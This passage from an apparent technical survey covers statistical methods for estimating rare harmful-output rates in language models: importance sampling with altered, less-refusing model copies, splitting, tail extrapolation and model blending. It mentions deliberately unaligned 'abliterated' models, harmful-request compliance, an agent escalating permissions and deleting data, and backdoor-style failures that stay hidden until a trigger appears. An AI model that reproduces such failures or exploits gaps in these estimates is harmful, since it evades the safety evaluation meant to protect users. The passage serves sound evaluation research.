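The reference values limit how much this comparison can show. They came from 10,000 samples per request, so a probability of one in 1,000 rests on about 10 failures, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 1.8 in 1,000. A probability of one in 10,000 typically rests on only one. The comparison left out requests for which brute force found no failures, so it did not test the smallest estimates.

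For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was five in a trillion, but the most dangerous of 25 paraphrases had an estimate of 1.5 in 1,000. Direct sampling supports the high estimates. In a set of requests to Phi-4, each sampled 100 times, 31% produced at least one harmful answer in their most dangerous wording, compared with 5% in their original wording. But no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm the estimate of five in a trillion, and by Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem, an estimate from too few samples is usually too low.

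The paraphrases also show that q(x) for one wording is a poor guide to p. To estimate p, the tester needs a proposal for prompts as well as answers, and multiplies the two weights. Each test can then return values other than 0 and 1. The Cauchy-Schwarz argument still works if the average squared result for a prompt replaces q(x), so prompts whose answers have uneven weights need more tests.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

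Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered copy specifically to be a good proposal. If a share r of its outputs shows the target event, the relative variance of the estimate is

(1/n)[(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

where χ² measures how unevenly the weights are spread among the outputs that show the event. Training therefore has two aims. It rewards the copy for a score that tracks the event, and it penalizes the copy for diverging from the original model at each token. The penalty becomes stronger when the observed weights are too uneven.

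The score only needs to correlate roughly with the event, because the estimate still counts only outputs that meet the event's yes-or-no definition. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the score could track deletion commands alone. High-scoring outputs that are not failures only waste samples. Low-scoring failures are more harmful, because the copy may learn to avoid them, and the estimate will then usually be too low.

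The study covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. Most events were the appearance of a particular token in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. These events have little to do with danger, but their rates can be checked because the original model assigns the target token a probability at every step. Adding up these probabilities until the target first appears or the output ends gives an unbiased estimate of its rate. For the rarest GPT-2 events at 50 tokens, the reference rates had a relative standard error of 0.74%.

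The table shows how many samples it took for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate on GPT-2. The last column also counts the training of the altered copy.

| Event | Rate | Plain samples | Importance samples | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token in 50 | 10 to 100 in a billion | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three tokens in order, in 10 | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
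| Three tokens in any order, in 10 | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three common tokens in order, in 10 | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |

In the last row, the method took about 59 times as much total computation as plain sampling. For the three-token events, training the copy and sampling from it took about as much computation as generating 70,000 plain outputs. Plain sampling needs about 3/p outputs to reach this precision, so the method saves computation only when p is below about one in 23,000.

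A factor of ten is a loose standard, and the savings in samples shrank as the researchers tightened it, at most to a factor of about three. Events that can happen in many different ways, such as the three tokens in any order, were also harder. The altered copy has to produce every order in roughly the right proportions, but training can easily make it favor only a few. Gemma-2 needed more samples than GPT-2 for single tokens of similar rarity, 1,445 compared with 349 at a length of 10.

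### What access each method needs

| Study | What the proposal chooses | Access needed | Lowest rates checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Starting situations | Control of the start; records of weaker versions | About 1 in 110,000 |
| Wu and Hilton | Prompts | Parameters; a formula for the prompt distribution | 1 in a billion |
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Parameters; examples of the behavior | About 1 in 10,000 |
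| Yang and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Parameters; a score that tracks the event | 1 in a billion |

A tester who sees only a model's answers can still apply importance sampling to prompts. To apply it to answers, the tester also needs the original model's probability for every token the proposal generates. Building the altered copies in these studies also required access to the model's parameters. In principle, a tester with only output probabilities could use the same model with extra instructions as the proposal. Angell and colleagues suggest work on methods that need only this level of access.

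They also extend the formula to conversations and to models that reason before answering. User messages and tool results have the same probability under both models given the same earlier text, so they cancel out of the weight. The model's reasoning does not cancel, so the weight must include every reasoning token, possibly thousands, even if the judge reads only the final answer. Neither study tested reasoning models or agents.

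### Whether an altered model fails in the same way

The weights correct for failures that the altered copy produces but the original almost never would. Those outputs get tiny weights and do little harm beyond wasting samples. The weights don't correct for failures that the original produces but the copy almost never does, because a limited sample will probably contain none of them. The estimate will then usually be too low, and the observed weights won't reveal the error. Yang and colleagues note that nearly equal weights in a sample can't show that the copy covers failures the sample missed.

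In the two studies of altered copies, the estimates agreed with the reference rates mostly for short outputs, simple events or fairly common failures. The agreement may not extend to dangerous behavior. A copy altered to comply more readily might begin helping in its first sentence, while the original's rare failures might begin as refusals and turn into compliance later. The mismatch between copy and original could be larger for deception, because an altered copy may deceive where the original would be honest, and vice versa.

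A tester who has a few failures that the original model produced on a prompt, perhaps from deployment logs, can use them to check the proposal directly. Dividing each failure's weight w by n gives the amount that failure would have added to the estimate. If this amount is often close to p̂ or larger, the proposal is missing an important part of the rate. The check takes only one pass of each failure through both models, but it isn't possible for a behavior that nobody has yet seen the original model produce.

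## Splitting a rare event into a series of less rare ones

Splitting estimates the failure rate in stages and keeps the original distribution, whereas importance sampling changes the distribution to make failures common. The tester gives every answer a severity score and measures what share of answers reach a mild level, then what share of those reach a higher level, and so on up to failure. Multiplying these shares gives the failure rate. Engineers call one common form of the method subset simulation.

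### From one level to the next

Let S be the severity of an answer and L₁ < L₂ < … < L_m a series of levels, where reaching L_m counts as failure. An answer that reaches one level has also reached all the lower ones, so

p = P(S ≥ L₁) · P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) · … · P(S ≥ L_m | S ≥ L_(m−1))

The tester doesn't have to choose the intermediate levels beforehand, because the results can set them:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from the stated distribution, run the model on each and score the answers.
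2. Keep the 100 prompts with the most severe answers. The lowest score among them becomes the first level.
3. Make a small random change to each surviving prompt and run the model again. Accept the new prompt only if its answer still reaches the level. Otherwise, count the old prompt again. Continue from the result until there are 1,000 samples at or above the level, including the original 100.
4. Keep the most severe 100 of these, which sets the next level, and return to step 3.
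5. Stop when at least a tenth of the current samples are failures. Multiply 0.1 for each completed level by the share of failures in the last set.

If three levels are complete and 250 of the last 1,000 samples are failures, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.25, or one in 4,000.

The new samples in step 3 must follow the original distribution, restricted to answers above the level, so the tester also rejects some changes that make the prompt less likely under that distribution. If a new prompt is half as likely as the old one, the tester accepts it only half the time. This procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws each sample by modifying the one before it.

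### The cost of a one-in-a-million estimate

Suppose for now that all the samples are independent. Each factor is then a share of N tests, and its relative variance is (1 − p₀)/(Np₀), as in plain random testing for a rate of p₀. When the tester multiplies independent estimates, their relative variances very nearly add up, so with m levels

(relative standard error)² ≈ m(1 − p₀)/(Np₀)

A rate of one in a million can be split into six levels, each with a one in ten chance of being passed. With 1,000 samples at each level, the formula gives a squared relative error of 6 × 0.9/100 = 0.054, so the relative error is about 23%. This takes about 6,000 tests, or 5,500 if the samples that pass each level count toward the next level's 1,000. Plain random testing would need about 18 million tests for the same precision.

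The advantage grows as failures become rarer, because each tenfold drop in the rate adds only one level. Estimating a rate of one in a billion with a relative error of about 29% takes 9,000 tests across nine levels, compared with about 12 billion plain random tests.

Keeping exactly the top tenth fixes every completed factor at 0.1, so the error is now in the levels. The hundredth-highest score in a sample of 1,000 may be a little above or below the true top-tenth mark, and this changes how many steps remain before failure.

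### Why the real error is larger

The samples above a level are not independent, since each is a modified copy of another. If the 1,000 samples at each level after the first are only as informative as 300 independent ones, the relative error in the six-level example rises from 23% to about 40%. Errors can also carry over between levels, because the late samples all descend from the few that passed the early levels. In the worst case, the errors of about 9.5% at all six levels are in the same direction and add up to 57%.

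Larger changes to each prompt make the new samples less alike, but fewer of the changed prompts stay above the level. If the tester accepts 30% of the changes, a chain of ten samples contains fewer than four different prompts on average. Repeating the whole procedure from fresh prompts gives a more reliable estimate of the random error than the formula does.

### What splitting requires

Splitting doesn't need the prior that expected information gain requires, or the proposal that someone has to build or train for importance sampling. It uses the results at each level to choose where to test next, and it counts all samples at a level equally, which avoids the errors that importance weights can introduce. A test at each level is also much more informative than a direct test for failure. If a sample has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the next level, the outcome has an entropy of 0.47 bits,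 compared with 0.00002 bits for a direct test with a one-in-a-million chance of failure.

Splitting requires a graded score that rises as a sample gets closer to failure, whereas plain random testing needs only a yes-or-no judgment. It also requires a way to make small changes to a sample without departing from the original distribution. This is easy for lists of numbers but hard for real user messages, because nobody has a formula for how likely each message is. The language-model versions of splitting handle this problem differently, so they estimate failure rates under different distributions.

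### RARETRAP

Eshra and colleagues avoid the problem by generating their own prompts. Their method, RARETRAP, draws 200 numbers from a normal distribution. A fixed random map, based on how a small language model represents words, turns them into a 40-token prompt. Changing the numbers slightly changes the prompt, and the normal distribution provides the probabilities for accepting or rejecting the change. The tester needs to see only the target model's answers. The prompts are meaningless strings of characters from many scripts.

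The researchers studied two behaviors that can waste computing resources, answers of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition. They scored repetition by the share of short word sequences that occur more than once. Each run began with 200 random prompts and stopped there if at least 20 triggered the behavior. Runs stopped at this stage for 16 of the 40 combinations of open model, prompt map and behavior. The other 24 took between 1,900 and 3,700 tests.

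When every open model received the same prompts, the estimated rate of overlong answers ranged from 0.13% for one Nemotron model to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The rate for GPT-5.4 was about 1.3%, and in nearly all of its overlong answers, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have seen no text. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the rate estimated from 3,700 tests was 0.034%. If the samples had been independent, plain random testing would have needed about 100,000 tests to match that precision.

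These rates depend heavily on the prompt map. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the rate of overlong answers was 54.5% when the map used the model's own word representations and 0.93% when it used those of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues therefore call their results "controlled reference measures" rather than deployment rates.

They compared RARETRAP with plain random testing on four combinations, running RARETRAP five times on each. For all four, the average RARETRAP estimate was within the 95% interval from plain testing. They claim accuracy only over the range of rates these checks covered.

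Other results in the study suggest larger errors. For Qwen3-14B, the estimated rate was 3.9 in 1,000 for answers of at least 20,000 tokens, but 7.6 in 1,000 for answers of at least 32,768. Every answer that passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one, so the second true rate can't be larger than the first. The formula for independent samples gives each estimate an error of about 14%. Either correlation made the errors much larger than that, or the second run used a newly drawn map and therefore different prompts.

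Ties between scores cause another error. If a quarter of the samples reach a level because many have the same score, the correct factor is 0.25, but the procedure still multiplies by 0.1. In two runs on Qwen3-14B with 100 numbers per prompt instead of 200, a level was no higher than the one before it. The correct factor for such a step is 1, so multiplying by 0.1 would make the estimate ten times too low. The researchers reported no estimate for either run.

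### Splitting partly written answers

Changing the prompt works well when similar prompts get similarly severe answers. The open models in the RARETRAP study always chose the most likely next token, so the prompt alone determined the answer. When a model samples its answers at random, a severe answer may be mostly due to chance, in which case a slightly changed prompt gets an ordinary answer. If severity depended only on chance, one new answer in 1,000 would pass the third level.

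*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and applies splitting to unfinished answers. The method starts many answers with equal weights that sum to 1. Every few tokens, it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies some answers and drops others so that each group has about the same number, and divides each group's total weight equally among its members. When the answers are complete, the total weight of the failures is the estimated probability of failure on that prompt.

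Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look likely to fail and 990 look ordinary. After the regrouping there are 500 of each. Each answer that looks likely to fail now has a weight of 0.00002 and each ordinary one has a weight of 0.00198, so the first group still has 1% of the total weight but gets half of the computation. The original model writes every token, and the estimate is unbiased however the method forms the groups.

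The grouping determines the precision. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and used a separate classifier to score each story's toxicity. For one prompt, about 1.05 million plain random samples gave a toxicity rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Each run of the method used 14,336 samples. The table shows how many times as many samples plain random sampling would need for the same precision.

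| How the method groups unfinished stories | Gain over plain random testing |
|---|---|
| Internal activations early on, toxicity score later (best version) | 2.16 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 0.38 |
| At random | 0.18 |

Using the toxicity score throughout was worse than not splitting at all. A story that will turn toxic usually opens like any other, so the early score is nearly useless and the method copies the wrong stories. The model's internal activations held more information about how a story would end.

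Even the best version's estimates had a standard deviation of about 160% of the true rate, while ideal splitting with 14,336 tests over five levels would have an error of about 12%. The average estimate was within about 4% of the reference rate, but the reference rate itself has an error of about 28% because it is based on only about 13 toxic stories.

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B with harmful requests, using 1,024 samples per run. In three categories of harm, the best method's average estimates differed from the reference rates by 14% to 26%. Those reference rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, which plain random testing can measure without much difficulty, so the results are little evidence about rarer behavior.

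The new method's samples remain useful if the definition of failure changes, which is an advantage over importance sampling. After running each method with a strict toxicity threshold, the researchers used the same samples to estimate the rate for a looser one. The two importance-sampling methods gave estimates about 60% too low, because their proposal distributions favored stories that met the strict definition. Estimates from the versions of the new method that used internal activations were within about 2%.

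### Tilting instead of cutting

Some methods that statistical physicists use to study rare events favor severe samples gradually, without fixed levels. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts one of these. The method multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(−λφ), where φ is the answer's score and λ controls how strongly the method favors extreme scores. To sample from this tilted distribution, it cuts the current answer at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version depending on how the score changed.

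The tester repeats this with stronger and stronger tilts. Samples from neighboring tilts overlap, as successive levels do in splitting, and the tester uses this overlap to reweight the samples and recover the original distribution. The method therefore combines splitting and importance sampling.

Dorman and colleagues applied it to 100-token answers to a single prompt from an 8-million-parameter story model. One of their scores was a standard index of how hard a text is to read, which should be low for children's stories. They generated about 400 million tokens with each method. The tilted samples covered extreme scores that were rare or absent in the 4.2 million plain samples. The texts rated hardest to read were mostly nonsense, with one syllable repeated dozens of times.

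The researchers had no independent way to check their estimates for the most extreme scores. When they doubled the length of the sampling chains, some of those estimates changed by nearly 100%. They conclude that the estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

### Splitting inside the model

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Unlike text, activations are easy to change by small amounts. Their method, GA-AMLS, collects activations from 65,536 ordinary prompts, fits a probability distribution to them and runs the splitting procedure on that distribution. As in Wu and Hilton's study, the failure is a chosen token becoming the most likely next one. The severity score measures how far that token is ahead of or behind the most likely other token. This score is nearly ideal for splitting because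 it has a useful value for every activation, even when the chosen token is very unlikely.

The method keeps the top 40% of 2,000 samples at each level, so estimating a rate of one in a billion takes about 23 levels. Parulekar and Liu tested it on Wu and Hilton's models and prompt distributions. Their loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates by the same factor about equally. The table converts each average loss into the size of the single overestimate that would produce it.

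| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting on activations | 110 times | 750 times | 250 times |
| Extrapolation, recombined activations | 1,300 times | 830 times | 650 times |

The worst cases dominate these averages, so most estimates were closer. Wu and Hilton's two importance-sampling methods did worse than both because, without the correction based on known rates, they often returned zero. Recombined activations did best under a loss that heavily penalizes underestimates, because that method tends to overestimate. It was also 300 to 400 times faster than splitting.

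The estimate applies to the fitted distribution of activations, not to real prompts, and some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any text. The estimate's accuracy can also depend heavily on the choice of distribution. In a check on 12 tokens from the hardest prompt set, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with a normal distribution, compared with 8% with the heavier-tailed distribution that the researchers chose.

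Repeating the runs would not have exposed these errors, because the runs agreed closely even where all of them were far from the true rate. Parulekar and Liu ran the method five times on each of 264 combinations of token, model and prompt set, and differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors.

| Method | What it changes | Severity score | What the estimate refers to |
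|---|---|---|---|
| RARETRAP | Synthetic prompts | Length or repetition | Prompts from one random map |
| GA-AMLS | Internal activations | Target token's lead | Activations from a fitted distribution |
| Weighted Ensemble | Unfinished answers | Activations, then toxicity or harm | The model's answers to one prompt |
| Rare Event Analysis | Whole answers | Reading difficulty or probability | The model's answers to one prompt |

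None of these is the failure rate p for real traffic. The methods that work on answers come closest, because they estimate q(x), the probability of failure on prompt x, and x could be a real prompt. A tester could average these estimates over a random sample of real prompts, but each prompt would need its own run of perhaps thousands of answers.

### Failures without milder versions

Splitting can find a failure only if some milder behavior leads toward it. The overlong answers in the RARETRAP study barely met this condition. For one OLMo model, the levels went from 479 tokens to 992 and then to 20,000, because answers that didn't stop early often never stopped. Splitting still worked, since an answer that reached 1,000 tokens was much more likely than a typical one to run on to 20,000.

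Suppose instead that a model fails in two unrelated ways. In the first, which occurs once in a million prompts, severity rises step by step. The second occurs 10 times in a million, on prompts that contain a certain rare string. Without the complete string, the model answers normally and the severity score doesn't rise. The true failure rate is 11 in a million.

The tester runs the six-level procedure with 1,000 samples per level. Only the first 1,000 prompts are random draws, and there is a 99% chance that none contains the string. The later samples are slightly altered versions of prompts that scored high for other reasons, and the alterations almost never introduce the string. The estimate is then about one in a million, with an apparent error of 23%, but the true rate is 11 times higher.

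In the remaining 1% of campaigns, the first 1,000 prompts usually include one with the string. Its answer has the highest score, so it survives every cut, and its copies soon fill the sample. The estimate is then about one in 1,000, or 91 times too high. The average over all campaigns is still 11 in a million, so the method is unbiased here, but no single campaign gives an estimate near the true rate. If the whole procedure were repeated ten times, there would be about a 90% chance of getting the same wrong rate every time.

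These 6,000 tests give no more information about the sudden failure than 1,000 random ones would. If the first 1,000 prompts produce no such failure, the rule of three can only limit its rate to at most 3 in 1,000. Using random prompts for all 6,000 tests would raise the chance of seeing at least one such failure from 1% to about 6%.

A judge can often grade how much help an answer gives with a harmful request, so partial compliance can serve as an intermediate level. But if the first level is set at the score reached by the top tenth of answers, and 95% of answers are flat refusals that score zero, that level will also be zero. Dorman and colleagues note that such behaviors need a substitute score that varies smoothly and correlates with the behavior. A model's internal activations might provide one, as they did for the toxic stories. There may be no such score for a model that behaves well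 until a secret trigger appears in its input.

Weighted Ensemble does less badly in such cases because it keeps testing ordinary answers. In the example with two groups, half of the answers stay in the ordinary group. A sudden failure there turns up about half as often as in plain random testing and gets about twice the weight. The estimate for such failures is unbiased but less precise than one from plain random testing.

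## Extrapolating from behavior that is common enough to measure

Splitting follows a behavior through rising levels of severity until actual failures appear, whereas extrapolation stops earlier. The tester measures a related quantity where it is large, fits a curve to the measurements, and extends it to the rare value, as in Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation. The related quantity can also be the failure rate of a less safe version of the model, or the risk of the worst prompt in a small sample.

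An extrapolated estimate doesn't require the model to fail during testing. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) adds that importance sampling and splitting deliberately cause many severe failures, which may itself be dangerous. The drawback of extrapolation is that the estimate depends on the shape of the curve where the tester has no measurements.

### The Gumbel-tail forecast

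Jones and colleagues forecast how risky the worst prompt will be in a large deployment. They begin with the failure probability q(x) for each of m random prompts.

1. Convert each q to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises with q.
2. Keep the ten highest scores.
3. Estimate how rare each one is. The i-th highest score gets S = i/(m + 1), the estimated share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
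5. For a deployment of n prompts, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert it back to a probability with q = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose q is 10^−8 for the top one in 100 prompts and 10^−6 for the top one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. A straight line in step 4 means the exponent shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in prompts.

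| Prompts in deployment | Forecast of the highest q |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 0.3% |
| 1 billion | 9% |

The double logarithm keeps the forecast probability below 1. A line fitted to log q itself would reach 1 at a million prompts and then exceed it.

The tester can also calculate the overall failure rate p from the curve. In this example, p would be about 3 in 100 million, and more than 95% of it would come from prompts rarer than one in 1,000, so nearly the whole estimate would depend on the extrapolated part of the curve.

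The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes the possible tails with a shape parameter ξ, which is zero for an exponential tail, positive for a heavier one, and negative for a tail with an upper limit. Jones and colleagues assume that ξ is zero for the scores ψ. They support this by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the average loss falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises.

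Small changes in ξ can change the forecast greatly. If the curve in the example keeps its slope at one in 1,000 but ξ is 0.2, the highest q among a million prompts is 12% instead of 0.3%. If ξ is −0.2, it is 0.017%. An estimate of ξ from ten scores has a standard error of about 0.3, which is too large to distinguish these cases. A tester can at least refit the tail with different numbers of top scores and see whether the forecast changes, which is one of the checks that *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* proposes.

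### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested four Claude models. In most experiments, q was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with a log-normal fit, which assumes that all the scores ψ are normally distributed. The table converts each average log error into a factor.

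| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest q among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of prompts with q above a threshold (for one key word) | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one failure in deployment | 19 times | 330 times |

For the highest q, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that share and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least 2,500. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated in 34% of its forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 prompts cut the Gumbel-tail method's typical error from a factor of about 100 to about 22, but barely improved the log-normal fit.

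In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers also estimated q by sampling 100 to 500 answers per prompt and checking for a key word. The typical error was only a factor of 1.5, but these prompts were much riskier, and the deployments had at most 10,000 prompts. Sampling also removes much of the method's advantage. A prompt with no failures has no usable score, so the tester must see failures on at least ten prompts, and by then simple counting already gives a rough estimate of p.

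The forecasts can also help testers decide how to spend their budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attack prompts. This led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

### A later test on real prompts

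Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose because its error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest score in a set only eight times as large (2,050 prompts), and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

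Their analysis divides the error into three parts. The first is noise, which usually pushes a forecast based on ten scores upward. With 1,000 prompts, the method treats the highest score as a one-in-1,001 event, but on a logarithmic scale its true rarity averages about one in 1,780. The line therefore rises too steeply, which helps explain why only a third of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were underestimates. A different formula for S in step 3 can remove the average bias, but not the noise.

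The second part is curvature in the tail, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third comes from rare kinds of prompts missing from the sample, and it makes the forecast too low. A sample of 1,000 prompts will usually miss an especially dangerous kind that makes up one prompt in 10,000, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten such prompts. The prompts Jones and colleagues generated for each substance were probably more alike than real traffic, which would have made this problem less likely.

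No curve fitted to the common prompts can correct for a kind of prompt that the sample lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained the model so that its highest scores would follow the line. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model. They recommend checking the trained model with measurements that the training didn't use, because a model can learn to lower its scores without becoming safer. (Angell and colleagues also use extreme value theory to predict the risk of unseen requests, starting from their importance-sampling estimates of q.)

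### Repeated attempts at one prompt

An attacker may try the same prompt 1,000 times, while the tester can collect only 16 answers per prompt. If each attempt at a prompt has probability q of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k, averaged over prompts. A common forecast plots the logarithm of this chance against the logarithm of k and extends a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this forecast is often wrong. The share of prompts with no failure may be the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly as k grows and a small term that shrinks slowly. A small experiment mainly measures the large term, but the small term determines the result at large k.

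They instead assume q follows a beta distribution across prompts, and spend more of the budget on prompts that have rarely or never produced the behavior. For a related estimator, their formula samples the most answers from prompts with q near 1/(2k), or one in 2,000 when k is 1,000. When they checked against 10,000 answers per prompt, their forecasts were more accurate than the straight line's.

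The beta assumption adds information that isn't in the data. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that counts from n answers per prompt determine only the averages of q, q² and so on up to qⁿ. When k is larger than n, the forecast for k attempts also depends on the averages of higher powers. Different distributions of q can therefore fit the data equally well but give different forecasts, even with unlimited prompts. In four public sets of results on mathematics and programming problems, 16 answers per problem left the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts uncertain by factors ranging from 1.5 to more than 2,600. This limit doesn't apply to p, which involves one attempt per prompt.

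### Blending two models

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, estimate q for a single harmful request by extrapolating from one model to another. They used Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" copy, altered so that it seldom refuses. At each token, they blend the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities:

blend = α · original + (1 − α) · altered

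The original model corresponds to α = 1. The blending step is closely related to a method in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, which extrapolates beyond the two models to exaggerate their difference and bring out rare behavior. Pernice and Aranguri's procedure has three steps.

1. Start at α = 0.95 and move toward the altered model in steps of 0.05, sampling 10 answers at each setting, until at least half of them comply with the request.
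2. Move back toward the original, sampling up to 100 answers at each setting, until none comply.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, using settings with rates below 50%, and extend it to α = 1.

If 10% of answers comply at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, a straight line through the logs of these rates predicts a rate of one in 100,000 for the original model (α = 1). A straight line is reasonable for a single choice between a complying token and a refusing one, because blending makes the log-odds of that choice exactly linear in α, and the log rate is nearly linear while compliance is rare. For answers with many tokens, the linear relationship is an empirical finding.

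The claimed 30-fold reduction in sampling applies to ranking requests, not to estimating their rates accurately. Pernice and Aranguri took requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts, and kept those with no compliance in 100 answers from the original model. They then measured how well each method separated the requests that drew at least one compliant answer in 100,000 from those that drew none. This test depends only on ranking, so a method whose estimates were all 100 times too low could do just as well. On this test, their method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers.

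The method also beat importance sampling, but the comparison used the altered model itself as the proposal distribution, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found useful. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the method needs a second model in which the behavior is more common, and that the linear relationship may not hold in other settings.

The stopping rule in step 2 also biases the fit. If the true rate at some setting is 0.5%, only 39% of batches of 100 answers contain any compliance, and the average rate in those batches is about 1.3%. The fit leaves out batches with no compliance, so its points nearest the original model tend to be too high.

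### Where to put the tests

Let x be the strength of the alteration, so that x = 0 is the original model and x = 1 is the fully altered one. Suppose the log failure rate is linear in x, the tester can measure it only between 0.5 and 1, and every measurement is equally precise. With tests at the two ends of the range, the estimate for the original model is

y(0) = 2y(0.5) − y(1)

where y is the natural logarithm of the failure rate. If a share w of n measurements goes to 0.5 and each has variance σ², the estimate has variance (σ²/n)(4/w + 1/(1 − w)). This is the Neyman allocation problem with weights of 2 and 1. The best design puts two thirds of the measurements at 0.5 and one third at 1, for a variance of 9σ²/n. An equal split gives 10σ²/n.

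Hoel and Levine derived the general rule for extrapolation designs in 1964, according to *Robust designs for one-point extrapolation* (Wiens and Xu, 2008). Engineers use these designs in accelerated testing, which wears out parts under high stress to predict how long they will last in normal use. When the stress of normal use is close to the lowest test stress, the best design runs nearly all the tests at that lowest stress. In one example in *Experimental Designs for Accelerated Degradation Tests Based on Linear Mixed Effects* (2021), the best design runs 95% of the tests there.

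Lower failure rates are harder to measure precisely because they produce fewer failures. Suppose the rate is 50% at x = 1 and 7 in 10,000 at x = 0.5, so that the line gives one in a million at x = 0. The best design using these two settings puts about 99% of the tests at x = 0.5 and needs about 580,000 tests to estimate the rate at x = 0 with a relative standard error of 10%, compared with 100 million for plain random testing. Moving the lower setting to about 0.82, where failures are more common, reduces the total to about 87,000.

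That saving makes the design more vulnerable to curvature. If the true log rate includes a term cx², a line through two settings is too low at x = 0 by c times the lower setting, however many tests the tester runs. With c = 4, the estimated rate is about 7 times too low when the lower setting is 0.5 and about 27 times too low when it is 0.82. The tests can't reveal either error, because a straight line always passes exactly through two points.

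### What a third setting costs and detects

Adding a third setting at x = 0.75 makes it possible to detect curvature. The quantity y(0.5) − 2y(0.75) + y(1) is zero for a straight line and c/8 for the curve. Suppose each measurement is a batch of tests with about 10 failures, so σ² is about 0.1. The table shows the variance of the estimate at x = 0, in units of σ²/n, and the number of batches needed for an 80% chance of detecting c = 4 at the 5% significance level. The fourth design is the engineers' "4-2-1 rule", which *A General Simulation-Based Optimisation Framework for Multipoint Constant-Stress Accelerated Life Tests* (2025) compares with its own plans.

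| Share at 0.5 / 0.75 / 1 | Variance with a line | Variance with a quadratic | Batches to detect c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% / 0 / 33% | 9 | No estimate | Impossible |
| 60% / 10% / 30% | 10 | 730 | 141 |
| 53% / 20% / 27% | 11 | 421 | 80 |
| 57% / 29% / 14% | 13 | 350 | 71 |
| 35% / 47% / 18% | 17 | 289 | 53 |

Putting a tenth of the measurements in the middle costs no more precision than splitting them equally between the two ends. Correcting for curvature is much more expensive than detecting it. The last design is the best one for a quadratic, and its variance is still 32 times that of the best design for a line. For a cubic, the best possible variance is 9,801. (Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1965), in *On a Theorem of Hoel and Levine on Extrapolation Designs*, extend the underlying theorem to curves other than polynomials.)

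Some departures from the line are too small to detect anywhere in the tested range. In the example where the line gives one in a million, suppose the original model also fails in a second way, at a rate of 10 in a million, that the alteration doesn't affect. The true rate is then 11 in a million. At x = 0.5, the second kind of failure raises the measured rate by only 1.4%. Even if the tester knew the exact rate from the first kind alone, detecting the difference would take about 57 million tests. Plain random testing of the original model could estimate the true rate to within about 10% with 9 million tests.

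## How a wrong model misleads an information-seeking design

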